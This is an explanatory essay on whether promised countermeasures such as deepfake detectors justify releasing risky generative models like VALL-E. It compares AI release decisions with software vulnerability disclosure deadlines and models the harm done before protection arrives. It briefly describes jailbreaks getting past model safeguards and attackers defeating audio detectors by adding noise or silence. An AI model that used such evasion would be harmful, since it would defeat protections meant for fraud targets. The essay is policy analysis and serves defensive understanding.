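# When a promised countermeasure justifies releasing a dangerous generative AI capability

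## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Generative AI models produce text, images, speech, software or protein designs on request. Many of these abilities can be misused. For example, a model that can read a novel aloud in its author's voice can also be used to impersonate the author in a call to their bank. Developers who publish such a capability often defend the decision by pointing to a countermeasure, which here means anything meant to reduce the harm from misuse. The countermeasure is sometimes already running on the day of release, but often it is only a plan or a hope, and the case for releasing then rests on a forecast of what the developer or somebody else will do later. A promised countermeasure is one that a developer cites to defend a release before the countermeasure works and before anyone uses it.

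One example is Microsoft's VALL-E, which can speak any text in a stranger's voice from a three-second recording. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. An audio compressor called EnCodec turns sound into a sequence of discrete codes. A language model, like those used in chatbots, then learns to continue such a sequence, given the new text and the three-second sample.

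Wang and colleagues end the paper with one paragraph on risk. They concede that VALL-E could help someone fool a voice-identification system or impersonate a particular person, but write that "it is possible to build a detection model" to tell whether VALL-E made a given clip. They did not build one, and none of their experiments tests whether it can be done. In a fuller ethics statement on the project page, *VALL-E Family*, Microsoft writes that a version for unseen speakers "in the real world" should include a detection model and a check that the speaker has approved the use of their voice. Microsoft did not commit to building the detector in either place, and it gave no date or required error rate.

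The VALL-E paper gives the design and size of the networks, the training settings, the hardware (sixteen V100 graphics processors) and the training data (a public collection of 60,000 hours of English audiobook recordings). A demo page lets anyone hear the results. Microsoft withheld the code and the trained model, AI Business reported in *Microsoft’s VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio*, so the VALL-E statement defended only the publication of the method.

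In August 2023, seven months after the VALL-E paper, Plachtaa (2023) released *VALL-E X*, a trained reproduction of Microsoft's multilingual follow-up system. Anyone can download it, the licence permits almost any use, and it runs on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Wu, Tseng and Lee (2024), at National Taiwan University, published a detector in *CodecFake* in June 2024, seventeen months after the VALL-E paper. That same month, Microsoft researchers were still writing in *VALL-E 2* (2024) that "it is possible to build a detection model" and in *VALL-E R* (2024) that one "could be developed".

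### The premises

The VALL-E paragraph compresses a longer argument. Written out, it has five premises:

1. People can misuse the capability. The lab concedes this, and it influences how easily they can do so by choosing what to publish.
2. A countermeasure will exist. The lab controls this if it builds the countermeasure itself, and otherwise does not.
3. The countermeasure will work against people who adapt to it. The lab can test for this but cannot settle it.
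4. Those exposed to the misuse will use the countermeasure. This is outside the lab's control, except where the countermeasure sits inside the lab's own service.
5. The benefits of release outweigh the harm done before then. The lab controls the release date and not much else here.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, analyzed several of these conditions well before the present generation of models. On misuse, they point out that publication most helps people who can apply a piece of research but could not have discovered it. A skilled engineer can use a paper alone, while a trained model is useful even to someone who could never have paid for the training. A lab can therefore influence who is able to misuse its work by choosing how much to release, and Microsoft had chosen a partial release.

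A lab that leaves the countermeasure to others is relying on them to find the work worth doing, and research incentives favour attacks over defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that breaking a trusted system makes a neat paper, while a defence has to hold against every attack anyone tries, including attacks that appear after publication. Some weaknesses may also have no easy remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud worked because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, which a software patch can't change.

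A detector that could recognise the cloned voice would have helped only if someone had been running it on that call. That would have meant monitoring private conversations, paying for the computing and putting up with false alarms. Adoption, meaning the share of exposed people, platforms or systems that use a countermeasure, is therefore separate from accuracy.

Whether attackers can adapt to a countermeasure is a separate question. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes detectors that relied on stretches of perfect digital silence in fake speech. Other researchers defeated them by adding noise or inserting silence recorded in a real room. The equivalent for language models is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful tasks. According to the *International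 AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time in late 2025.

Existence, robustness and adoption must all hold, so moderate confidence in each gives rather little confidence that all three do. If a lab sees an 80% chance that the countermeasure exists, an 80% chance that it survives adaptation if it exists, and an 80% chance that it is widely adopted if it survives, the overall chance of protection is about half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

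The premise about harm depends on the unprotected period, which is the time between the release of a capability and the point at which a working countermeasure is in wide use. The Taiwanese detector did not by itself end that period for VALL-E-style speech, because research code protects nobody until a bank or telephone company runs it. A lab can shorten the period by delaying release. It can also try staged release, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2. This means publishing in steps, by model size or group of users, with time to observe the effects between steps.

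The benefits of release go well beyond security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left the ordinary benefits of open research out of their framework, and they allow that these could justify a publication that makes misuse worse on balance. That seems right, but a lab that relies on those benefits has changed its argument, because if they would justify release with no protection at all, the promised countermeasure is not part of the justification.

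### Kinds of countermeasure and states of readiness

Some countermeasures detect a model's outputs. Researchers at Meta, for instance, trained a classifier to recognise speech from their own voice model, Voicebox. Others block misuse at the model. The consent check on Microsoft's project page would stop VALL-E from cloning a voice whose owner had not agreed. A misuse classifier, which is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers, stops the main model from responding to harmful requests. Other countermeasures strengthen the target, as a software patch does. RW-VoiceShield, one of the tools in King's review, alters a person's recordings before publication so that voice-conversion software makes a much poorer imitation from them.

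The kind of countermeasure largely determines who has to act. The developer can block misuse by changing only its own system, at least while the model stays on its servers. Detection depends on the recipients of the content, or the platform that carries it, to check it. Strengthening the target requires action by the potential victims or the firms that serve them.

Countermeasures of the same kind can differ in how ready they are when the capability is released. A countermeasure may already be in use, which is the aim of coordinated disclosure in computer security. The finder of a flaw tells the software maker privately and publishes after a patch or a deadline, by which time automatic updates may have delivered the patch to most users. The countermeasure may also ship with the release, as the safeguards of Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 did. It may be only a promise by the lab.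 In *Voicebox* (2023), the Meta team wrote that they planned to investigate "artificial fingerprints" that would make the model's speech trivial to spot. Or the lab may expect others to provide the countermeasure. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that when Salesforce released a text generator in full in 2019, its chief scientist, Richard Socher, argued that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against malicious uses.

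The VALL-E sentence falls short even of that last state. Wang and colleagues wrote that a detector could be built, but they didn't expect anyone in particular to build one.

A countermeasure can be released without being used. A misuse classifier on the developer's servers protects from the first request, but a detector that a lab publishes alongside its model has no users on the first day, so the lab can only predict whether people will adopt it. Meta may have recognized this problem. It had far better evidence for its detector than Microsoft had for its hypothetical one, but as King notes, it still withheld both the Voicebox model and the code, citing the risks of misuse.

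### Hosted models and open weights

Whether a lab can add protection after release depends mostly on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on the servers of the developer or a partner, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, cut off a user or quickly install a new filter. It can also choose restricted access, letting only vetted users run the model. Microsoft described its voice-cloning model VALL-E 2 as purely a research project, with no plans for public access, but has since begun to offer voice cloning as a hosted product. Its *MAI-Voice-2* imitates a speaker from 10 to 60 seconds of audio and is available through the company's Foundry service.

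Open weights are model parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that the developer publishes for download. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machine, alter it and pass it on. The developer cannot recall or update those copies. Microsoft, for example, openly released the speech generator *VibeVoice* (2025) on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later it removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". The removal could not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

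Keeping weights private delays wider access to a capability, though perhaps not for long. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

### Detectors, watermarks and provenance metadata

A detector estimates from the content alone whether AI made a text, image, video or recording. A major advantage is that it doesn't require help from whoever built the generator. But it has to rely on traces in the content, and those traces change. King regards speech from a generation method new to the detector as one of the field's fundamental problems.

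A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a generator adds to content as it produces it, and that a matching program can later detect. It works only if the generator's developer cooperates. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for AI content, describes the approach as promising but no "silver bullet". King calls audio watermarking a mature technology and adds that it is hard to know how many speech products use it.

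Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how the file was made, most often in C2PA, a format maintained by an industry coalition. The signature exposes tampering with the record, but it doesn't stop anyone from removing the record, and a screenshot of an image doesn't carry it. A listener can therefore infer little from a missing watermark or record, because the clip may be genuine or may come from a tool that never marked its output.

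### True and false positives

A detector can miss AI-made items or flag genuine ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these two errors. The true positive rate is the share of AI-made items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. Most detectors produce a score, and whoever deploys one has to choose the threshold at which an item is flagged. A lower threshold flags more AI-made items but also more genuine ones.

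Meta's Voicebox detector made no errors when it had to tell synthetic speech from untouched recordings. Meta suspected that the detector was simply recognising traces of the vocoder, the component that turns the model's output into sound, so it repeated the test with genuine recordings that had been run through the same vocoder. Accuracy fell to 91% when Voicebox had generated 90% of the speech in a clip, and to 70% when it had generated 30%. In the 90% condition, the detector caught 94% of the synthetic clips, and 88% of the clips it flagged were synthetic. With equal numbers of real and synthetic clips, that implies a false positive rate of 0.942 × (1/0.881 − 1), or about 13%. On a telephone line where one call in a thousand is a clone, a detector with the same rates would catch about nine of the ten clones in every 10,000 calls and wrongly flag about 1,270 genuine callers.

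Speech researchers often report the equal error rate instead. This is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine speech, and guessing gives 50%. Wu and colleagues used it when they in effect tested the VALL-E statement. Detectors trained on a standard collection of older fake speech had equal error rates of 10% and 14% on an open reimplementation of VALL-E, and of 33% to 36% on clips from Microsoft's VALL-E X demo page. Wu and colleagues then trained a detector on genuine speech passed through EnCodec, the compressor inside VALL-E. The rates dropped to 0.4% on the reimplementation and 5.6% on the demo clips, though the second figure comes from only 36 utterances.

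Wang and colleagues were right that someone could build a detector. It worked because its builders knew which compressor to train on. The same detector design, trained on a poorly matched compressor, had an error rate of 59% on the VALL-E speech, which is worse than guessing. Plachtaa had replaced EnCodec's decoder on 30 August 2023 to improve the sound, and Wu and colleagues did not test that version.

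## How software flaws are disclosed, and what carries over to AI

Computer security has an established practice, called coordinated or responsible disclosure, of holding back dangerous knowledge until a protection is ready, and AI developers have often borrowed its language. When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, it called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe found that researchers who published similar models in full also defended their decision with arguments from software security. Both sides assumed that AI misuse resembles a software flaw closely enough for the lessons to carry over.

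### From private report to installed patch

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the program's maker didn't intend, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. An exploit is a working method for using the flaw. Coordinated disclosure starts when the finder privately sends a technical description to the vendor, the company or volunteer project that maintains the software. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, an American centre that checks reports and contacts vendors. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how it takes on a case.

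The vendor then confirms that the flaw is real, decides how urgent it is, isolates it and writes a patch. Some flaws have no complete fix, and for those CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* recommends measures that reduce the harm. Publication follows, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a shared public catalogue. The guide's final phase is to promote deployment, since a patch protects only the people who install it.

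A fix can be slow to reach users. Willis (2025), writing for Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, distinguishes two delays. The familiar "patch gap" is the time users take to install an available update. An "upstream patch gap" may come before it, for example when the maker of a phone's chip has fixed its driver but the phone's manufacturer has not yet included the fix in an update. The phone's owner remains exposed through both delays.

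### How long the finder waits

Security researchers have long disagreed about when to publish the flaws they find. Supporters of full disclosure wanted flaws published at once, so that users could protect themselves and vendors would feel pressure to act. Their opponents held that any publication before a patch exists exposes users needlessly, so the vendor should choose the date.

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a mailing list for security researchers, that as a compromise it would publish flaws 45 days after they were first reported, whether or not a patch existed. Alan Paller complained in Government Technology that waiting for the vendor "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", who don't need 45 days, but he accepted that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

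The 45-day rule still stands. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues against a shorter wait because 45 days is already difficult for a large organization to meet, and announcing a flaw nobody is exploiting may not serve the public. It also argues against keeping unfixed flaws quiet, since finders who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC shortens the period when it has evidence of attacks or the threat is especially serious, and extends it when the fix requires a change to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system.

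Project Zero chose a 90-day disclosure deadline. Its researchers had previously let vendors set the date for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019).

Project Zero has changed its policy more than once on when to publish a flaw that the vendor patches before the deadline. Willis (2021) compares the 2020 and 2021 rules. In 2020, Project Zero published on day 90 even if the patch had come out much sooner. Under the 2021 rule, called "90+30", it published 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. In Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, for example, a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 leads to publication on day 113. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, Project Zero published the details that day. A vendor that could finish the patch by day 104 could ask for a grace period, which moved publication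 to day 120. If attackers were already using the flaw, the deadline was seven days, with a three-day grace period.

In July 2025 Willis kept these periods and added an early notice. Within about a week of each report, Project Zero would name the vendor, the product, the filing date and the deadline, but give no technical details. The notice was meant to alert companies such as phone makers that a supplier had a flaw to fix, so that they would press for the patch. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these notices, lists reports filed on 30 October 2026 about Apple's image software, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

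By July 2025 Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The best known of these involved Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, which Project Zero kept private for 216 days.

### Why the deadline works

The deadline puts pressure on vendors because they cannot stop it. Of the 2,131 flaws that Project Zero had reported under the 90-day rule by July 2025, it had published 95 without a patch, so vendors met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. The team also found that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Other changes in the industry might explain part of the improvement, but the contrast with the earlier decade of open-ended waiting is large.

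Publishing an unpatched flaw exposes users to some risk, but Project Zero argued that this risk was small in practice. Its reports usually covered one link in a chain of flaws, and turning a report into a reliable attack took a lot of work. Anyone capable of that work could usually have found another flaw instead. This argument depends on exploits being hard to build, and AI has since made building them much easier.

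The finder of a software flaw did not create it, an attacker may already know about it, and silence would not remove it. A lab that publishes a voice cloner, by contrast, creates a danger that was absent, or at least weaker, while the model stayed private. The same lab promises the detector and decides whether it is late. Microsoft, for example, set no date for the VALL-E detector. If a detector never arrives, no outsider can push the lab to finish it by publishing a report, as the finder of a software flaw can do with a vendor.

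The order of events also differs. Project Zero keeps the dangerous details private while the vendor works on the patch, whereas a lab that releases a model before the countermeasure is ready gives attackers the capability from the start. The lab also loses its best incentive to finish the countermeasure, because it no longer needs a working detector in order to release the model.

A lab could imitate the disclosure deadline more directly by warning banks and telephone companies that it would publish a voice cloner in 90 days. The warning would help them prepare. But a software vendor under a deadline is fixing its own mistake, while the banks would be replacing a way of recognizing customers that worked until the lab made it unsafe.

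There is also little reason to think that 90 days would be enough. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who replicated GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software disclosure often involves a delay of only about a month, and he criticized OpenAI's delay of several months on that basis. A month can be enough to write a patch, but we can infer little from that about how long readers need to become more sceptical of fluent text, or how long a bank needs to change its identity checks.

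### The strain on disclosure in 2026

CVE entries for 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. The pace also seems to have picked up during the year. The public scoreboard Zero Day Clock showed 57,883 entries for the first eight months, so roughly four in ten of the year's entries came after August.

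VulnCheck had recorded attacks on 1,363 of the year's flaws, or about 1.4%. That share has been stable while the total number of flaws has doubled, so about twice as many are being exploited. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, cites a Google finding that exploitations had grown by almost 100%.

The percentage of published flaws that are exploited is also hard to interpret. Zero Day Clock's maintainers advise against using it because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws even if attackers' behavior doesn't change. The number of exploited flaws is therefore a better guide to harm, although it misses attacks that nobody noticed.

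Many of the additional flaws are minor. More than 90% of the reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received in recent years fell below its "high" severity level. But a Google analysis, summarized by Kovacs (2026) in *Google*, found that flaws discovered by AI were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the victim's machine from a distance. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered flaws, and a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping vulnerability research more than exploitation for the time being.

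Attackers are getting faster, though. By VulnCheck's figures, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The delay can be far shorter when someone publishes a demonstration exploit. The security firm CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks on flaws with a public demonstration began within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication.

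Attacks can begin the day after software flaws are published. OpenEMR is a free medical records system used by an estimated 100,000 providers. VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on 8 November 2026 and set up deliberately vulnerable copies of the software in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the first attacks arrived the next day. VulnCheck recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, but they came from only 12 internet addresses, so there may have been few attackers.

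Even secrecy before publication has become less reliable. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before the patch was public. When Project Zero introduced its early notices in 2025, Willis described them as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The notices name only a product, which is probably less than the programmer knew, but attackers now need much less information to turn a hint into an exploit.

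### Shorter deadlines

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero abandoned the 90+30 rule. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another 30 days gives users a false sense of safety. Several parties are also now more likely to find the same flaw. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it has little time to negotiate over each one.

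Under the new rule, Project Zero publishes a flaw's details a fixed time after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it, and no longer offers a grace period. The wait is 90 days for now and will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. With the 90-day wait, if a vendor issues a patch on day 83, users have seven days to install it before the details come out, compared with 30 under the old rule. If the vendor issues the patch on day 47, the details come out 13 days later than they would have under the old rule.

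Silvanovich treats a delay of zero between patch and exploit as a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attackers. VulnCheck's median of 80 days is compatible with this because it describes the typical exploited flaw, whereas a disclosure policy has to plan for the fastest attackers. The median does mean that many users may still have weeks to install a patch, though none can count on it.

Vendors persuaded Project Zero to shorten the period gradually. They warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared that staff would fix flaws with a deadline before more severe flaws without one, and that some vendors would stop trying to meet a date they considered impossible. Project Zero kept its exceptions for flaws under attack and flaws that others have already made public, and it may still allow more time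 for hardware.

Three days later Anthropic shortened its own disclosure periods. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons: AI models can help write fixes, and when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic will allow more time for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical standards. The new policy doesn't cover findings that no human has reviewed.

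| Finder | Days from report to publication | Days if attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, since 2000 | 45 | Fewer, case by case |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90, or 30 after an earlier patch | 7 |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 | 7 |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 | 7 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 | 7 |
| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | 7 |
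| VulnCheck | 120 | 7 |

The terms in VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* show that finders of software flaws have not agreed on a single disclosure period, although the largest finders are moving towards a month.

Anthropic also acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed its existing 90-day deadline without publication. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days. Many maintainers are volunteers, which is a reason for patience, but a deadline puts little pressure on anyone if the finder doesn't enforce it.

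Other organizations place more weight on the people who do the repairs. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed should not override a process built on human trust. Zorz (2026) describes OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*. The plan draws on a case involving the programming language PHP and lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. The curl project, by contrast, has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October 2026, partly so that more people can help assess and fix them.

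### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares what a publication gives to attackers with what it gives to defenders. How much attackers gain depends first on "counterfactual possession", meaning whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers. It then depends on whether they can understand and use the knowledge.

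Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defence that publishing is acceptable because another lab will soon publish the same thing. If every lab reasons this way, the capability spreads without anyone having judged it safe. They recommend that researchers make the decision they would want the whole field to make.

Defenders, too, benefit only from knowledge that they lacked and can use. Even then, people have to start working on a solution, an effective solution has to be possible, and somebody has to spread it without too much expense or effort. A solution may need action from one company, such as a change to a website's code, or from millions of people.

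Nearly every factor favors disclosing software flaws. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less.

In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Publication was normal by the standards of computer security, but those standards had developed around fixes that can be distributed over the internet.

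Knowledge can also help attackers far more than defenders. A design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker. Publishing a defensive tool such as an AI detector may help attackers too, because they can run their output through it and keep whatever passes.

### Social vulnerabilities

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse will often be harder to defend against than a software flaw, because AI imitates people and so interferes with social arrangements. The fraudsters who faked the chief executive's voice exploited the trust people place in familiar voices. That trust is also useful, and without it honest callers would lose time on every call while employees confirmed their identity some other way.

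Proposals to just warn the public about AI-written text face the same difficulty. Readers who become more suspicious may reject true reports along with false ones. A warning also shifts the work of protection from the lab to people who may have no good way to do it.

Publication may also teach defenders little. When the misuse takes place on a large platform such as Facebook, the defender employs many AI researchers who might well have reached the same insight themselves, whereas less skilled attackers would not have. For these reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

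They support this with examples rather than measurements, and "social vulnerability" covers problems that vary widely in difficulty. Some have a technical part that a few companies could fix. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, point out that American callers could easily fake the number on a recipient's screen, which makes a cloned voice more convincing. Telephone companies could make that harder without changing how anyone responds to a familiar voice, and a bank could stop accepting voices as proof of identity. The claim seems right for a grandparent who gets a call in a grandchild's cloned voice from an unfamiliar number, because neither fix would protect them.

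### Release practices for synthetic media

Ovadya and Whittlestone looked for practices that AI researchers could take from other fields, including coordinated disclosure. They focused on synthetic media (text, images, audio and video that software generates or alters) and used voice cloning as their main example of how a capability leads to lasting harm. Criminals first have to notice the technique and believe it would be useful to them. They then have to turn it into a working tool, which is much easier if somebody has published usable software than if they have to hire an engineer. Finally, they continue only if the returns are good enough.

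This progression, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call an "access ratchet", matters for timing because it is difficult to reverse. Once a technique is easy to use and known to be worthwhile, withdrawing the original code achieves little. The absence of misuse so far is weak evidence of safety, since misuse may begin only once someone packages the technique. Their example is Face2Face, a method for changing a person's facial expressions in live video. It had existed for three years without being turned into an easy-to-use product, and its creators had not shared their code.

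Ovadya and Whittlestone list several ways for a lab to delay release, including a fixed delay, like the one in software disclosure, and periodic evaluation, in which the lab reconsiders every two months or so in light of progress on countermeasures. Periodic evaluation suits a promised countermeasure better. A fixed delay assumes that somebody is working on the problem and will finish in time, while a lab that checks progress regularly can discover that nobody has started.

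Labs can also build protection into the generator by requiring the consent of the person it imitates, adding a watermark, keeping a central record of what it makes, or making its output easy to detect. The voice-cloning company Lyrebird asked users to read particular phrases aloud, which made it harder to clone someone from old recordings. Ovadya and Whittlestone consider all these measures imperfect and recommend using several together.

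A public warning about voice cloning may give criminals the idea, but telephone companies may not spend money on defences until the public is worried. Someone who finds a software flaw can largely avoid this problem by telling one vendor in private, but a lab with a voice cloner would have to tell every bank, telephone company and family at risk.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also think that restraint by individual labs has limits. Two harmless papers may become dangerous in combination, a field may advance in steps too small to seem alarming individually, and some labs may publish regardless. A delay can still help if defenders use the time. Ovadya and Whittlestone recommend creating institutions to manage releases. In 2019, researchers who received a request for a restricted model often checked the applicant by searching the web.

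### The case for openness

The best evidence for open publication comes from software. Peter Swire, a legal scholar whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, argued that publishing a program's code tends to help defenders more than hackers. Flaws are hard to hide, and publicity encourages other programmers to fix them. An army gains much less by publishing a map of its minefields, because outsiders have little to teach it.

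Project Zero makes a similar case for publishing technical details after a patch. Attackers already study patches to find out what changed, while most defenders lack the resources to. Publication gives defenders the same information, which helps them test whether the patch works and decide how urgently to install it. It also helps researchers design protections against a whole class of flaws.

Rowan Zellers, who helped build the fake-news generator Grover, applied this reasoning to language models. He argued that hiding a generator would not stop malicious actors, who could easily build their own, and that defenders needed examples to study. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that restriction can also do harm by concentrating power in a few labs and alarming the public about advances that are less threatening than they appear.

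The claim that attackers will get the capability anyway is strongest for well-funded states. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider every potential attacker, most of whom have less talent and computing power. The claim that defenders need examples is stronger, but a lab can meet that need without open publication by giving researchers restricted access to a generator or a large sample of its output. In both Swire's argument and Project Zero's, publication helps because somebody can then repair the software. Where no repair is available, publication may still help researchers study the problem, but it does less to protect people.

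### Models that find software flaws

Software disclosure practices carry over to AI best for generative models that search for software flaws, because the misuse takes place in software and most flaws can be patched. The events of 2026 support openness about individual flaws. If several models can find the same flaw, secrecy protects users for less time, so the vendor should hear about it quickly. Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their deadlines for this reason.

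The case for publishing the model itself is weaker. A patch fixes one flaw in one product, but the model can still be used to find flaws in other programs, including those on devices whose makers no longer issue updates. Publishing the model also helps people who could never have found a flaw or written an exploit on their own. Project Zero's old argument that anyone able to use its reports could have found a flaw anyway no longer holds if the model supplies the skill.

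Defenders also gain a great deal, because a vendor can run the model on its own code and fix the flaws it finds before attackers look for them. Anthropic includes a patch or other mitigation with its reports to maintainers where it can. The ability to fix flaws makes early access for defenders more valuable here than it would be for a voice cloner, and Anthropic arranged such access through Project Glasswing. A bank with early access to a voice cloner could train a detector, but it couldn't use the cloner to stop its customers from trusting familiar voices.

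Defenders are limited by the number of people available to check reports, test patches and install them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now requires federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, but its order does not cover a small clinic running OpenEMR. A head start for defenders therefore has to be long enough to install patches as well as write them. Researchers use economic models of disclosure timing to try to estimate how long that is.

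Shevlane and Dafoe's distinction between digital and social vulnerabilities still holds for these models, but it doesn't settle whether to release one. A lab that defends a release by citing patches is predicting that thousands of vendors and users will fix flaws faster than attackers can find and exploit them. In the software disclosure the lab is imitating, the finder only has to ask one vendor for one patch.

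## Estimating harm before protection arrives

A lab that releases a capability because protection is on its way accepts the harm that people do with it in the meantime. A simple model gives a rough estimate of that harm. Suppose misuse does damage at a steady rate, and the countermeasure stops a fixed share of it wherever people use it. The total harm H is then

H = ∫ h · (1 − e · a(t)) dt, from t = R to t = T

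- R is the release date, and T is the horizon, the date at which the lab stops counting.
- h is the harm that misuse would do each month with no protection, in any convenient unit, such as money stolen.
- e is effectiveness, the share of misuse that the countermeasure stops where it is in use.
- a(t) is adoption at time t, which stays at zero until the countermeasure exists.

The product e · a(t) is the share of all misuse stopped at time t. The integral adds up the misuse that gets through over the whole period.

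In an example with invented figures, misuse does 100 units of harm a month for 24 months, or 2,400 units if nothing stops it. A countermeasure with an effectiveness of 0.8 arrives at month 6. Adoption rises evenly from zero to 60% by month 18 and stays there. Adoption averages 30% over those twelve months, which is equivalent to 3.6 months of universal use, and the last six months at 60% add another 3.6. The countermeasure therefore prevents 7.2 × 100 × 0.8 = 576 units, or 24% of the harm. A perfect countermeasure that everyone adopted at month 6 would prevent 1,800 units, or 75%.

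Each row of the table below changes the example in the way described and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Units prevented | Share of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 576 | 24% |
| Only a 50% chance that the countermeasure ever arrives | 288 (expected) | 12% |
| Attackers adapt, and effectiveness halves from month 12 | 324 | 13.5% |
| Effectiveness is perfect | 720 | 30% |
| The countermeasure ships on release day | 864 | 36% |
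| Adoption climbs to 100% by month 18 | 960 | 40% |
| Perfect, and everyone adopts it at month 6 | 1,800 | 75% |

With these figures, getting everyone to use an imperfect detector helps more than perfecting a detector that 60% use.

The share of harm prevented doesn't depend on h, which is often the hardest number to estimate. A lab can therefore roughly estimate what share of fraud a promised detector would prevent without knowing how much fraud its model will cause. It needs h only to compare the harm with the benefits.

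The model also doesn't account for attackers choosing their targets. If 60% of banks can detect a cloned voice, a fraudster can call the other 40%. If half the attempts that the detector would have stopped succeed at an unprotected bank instead, the countermeasure prevents 288 units of harm rather than 576. The model can also underestimate the protection, since a fraudster who can't tell which banks have the detector may give up on all of them.

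### Reasons not to wait

If the lab in the example holds its model back until month 6, it avoids the first 600 units of harm but loses six months of benefits. Let b be the benefit per month, in the same units as the harm. For each month it delays, the lab loses b and avoids h · (1 − e · a(t)), which is 100 units at the start and 52 once adoption reaches 60%.

If b is above 100, the lab should release at once, with or without a countermeasure. If b is below 52, the harm exceeds the benefit even at full adoption, and the lab shouldn't release at all. The countermeasure changes the decision only when b is between 52 and 100. At b = 70, the best release date is month 13.5, when adoption reaches 37.5%. Releasing then produces a net gain of about 149 units by month 24, while releasing at month 0 produces a net loss of 144. This assumes that people adopt the countermeasure on the same schedule even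 while the model is still private, which is optimistic.

Uncertainty about whether the countermeasure will arrive makes waiting more attractive. If there is a 50% chance that it never arrives, immediate release has an expected loss of 432 units. A lab that waits can keep the model private if the countermeasure doesn't arrive, so waiting has an expected gain of about 74 units.

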